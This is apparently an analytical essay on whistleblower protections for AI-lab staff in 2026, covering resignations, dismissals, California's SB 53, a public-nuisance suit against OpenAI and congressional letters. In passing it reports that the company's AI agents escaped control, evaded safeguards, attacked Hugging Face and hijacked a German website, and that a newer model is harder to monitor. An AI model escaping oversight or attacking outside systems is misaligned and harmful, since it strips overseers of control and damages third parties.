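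Coxon needed a large audience. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that his letter drew more than 100 million views within days and brought three senators with very different views on AI behind the same bill. The article says this achieved what a decade of hearings had not, but that is premature because Congress has still not passed a law on frontier AI. Coxon was also due to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October, after its speaker, Julie Menin, urged AI whistleblowers to come forward (The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026)).

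David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had more reason to consider California's statute, which protects employees who tell the state that published safety reports are materially false. Someone in his position would know whether the reports were accurate. He had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. But a broken culture is not in itself a violation of law, so an employee who thinks the company as a whole is reckless but each of its statements is defensible has little to report to the Attorney General.

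A public resignation combines leaving and speaking up, which Albert Hirschman treated as alternatives. The researcher no longer has to fear dismissal, and the warning is more believable because the researcher has given up a very well-paid job. However, a researcher can resign from a company only once, and afterwards has no say in the next release. Confidentiality agreements also still apply after someone resigns, which may be one reason public resignation statements tend to contain general warnings and few test results.

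In the month Coxon left, Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices. His resignation may have contributed, but Anthropic was also under pressure from the White House and from the reaction to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The timing alone can't show which of these mattered.

### What the authorities did, and what insiders told them

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was already investigating OpenAI when it fired the three researchers. News of his subpoena and of the dismissals came on the same day, 1 October, but the subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. Nolan reports that the Federal Trade Commission had also begun to investigate safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

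The California Attorney General's public nuisance suit against OpenAI followed on 16 November (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). The complaint calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards while experimenting with its models, and assured the public that it kept these tests under strict control. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint also blames OpenAI's internal culture.

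An employee could have supplied some of this information, but the complaint does not show whether one did. Its allegations are "on information and belief", a standard legal phrase that does not indicate where the information came from. Much of the information about the attack was already public, and OpenAI had given the state some of the rest. If a whistleblower used the Attorney General's hotline, officials would have good reason to keep that secret.

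The two employees' warnings had little effect on the executives who heard them before the attack. The warnings would be very useful to the state in court, because OpenAI would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack if its own staff had told executives months earlier that monitoring was inadequate.

Congress responded mostly with letters. In August the office of Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, published one that asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and called for a full investigation. Casar found the company's reply inadequate, and in a follow-up he called its unwillingness to provide information "deeply concerning" and demanded full answers by 15 September. Individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to answer such letters.

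On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had released GPT-6 Astra, a model it admitted was harder to monitor, only weeks after its agents had evaded safeguards. The office also asked when OpenAI had learned that its agents had hijacked a German website. Outside researchers who investigated the hijacking suggested the company had known by June. Korbak had been studying why models like Astra were harder to monitor, so he could presumably have answered some of these questions better than the executives who received them. But SB 53 may not protect an employee who answers questions from Congress.

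The letter of 29 October is the clearest example of insider information reaching lawmakers. In it, Casar and 19 other House Democrats complained that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned the two employees' warnings about monitoring. They had to rely on a newspaper to learn of the warnings, so the information seems to have reached Congress through the press. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press.

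In their letter, the lawmakers asked OpenAI to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to say whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked the company to continue its pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They wanted answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November, but it is unclear whether OpenAI provided them.

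### How much the cases prove

None of these cases clearly shows a company changing a decision because an employee had a protected right to report. This is limited evidence that the law gives staff no extra influence, because neither side has much reason to publicise a concession, whereas dismissals often reach the press.

The concentration of cases at OpenAI is also hard to interpret. OpenAI may treat dissenting staff worse than other companies do, or its staff may be more willing to speak. Reporters also cover it heavily, particularly since the Hugging Face attack. A company could have no public disputes because everyone there is too frightened to object.

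The effects of publicity and law are hard to separate, even in the cases that ended well for staff. OpenAI retreated on its exit agreements after press coverage, but its lawyers may also have doubted that the terms would survive in court. When it later paused work on its most capable models, it had recently suffered a major security failure, it faced state and federal investigations, and 394 of its staff had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Losing several hundred employees could damage a company more than any fine under SB 53, while one researcher is easy to replace. The petition may therefore have given staff more leverage than their individual right to report, though neither effect can be measured.

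Motives are just as hard to establish. Supporters of dismissed staff tend to call the company's stated reason a pretext, while the company tends to call the safety dispute irrelevant. Both can be partly wrong, since a researcher may have broken a confidentiality rule that managers would have overlooked in someone less troublesome. The contributing-factor test allows for mixed motives, but only if the employee first made a legally protected report.

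That condition is a particular problem for safety staff because they routinely consult outside experts, as few people anywhere understand the newest models. OpenAI accused both Aschenbrenner in 2024 and the researchers in 2026 of mishandling sensitive information, and both disputes were partly about contact with outside experts. Each conversation with an expert risks breaking a broad confidentiality policy, so a company that wants to dismiss a researcher for reporting a concern may easily find a violation to cite as the official reason instead.
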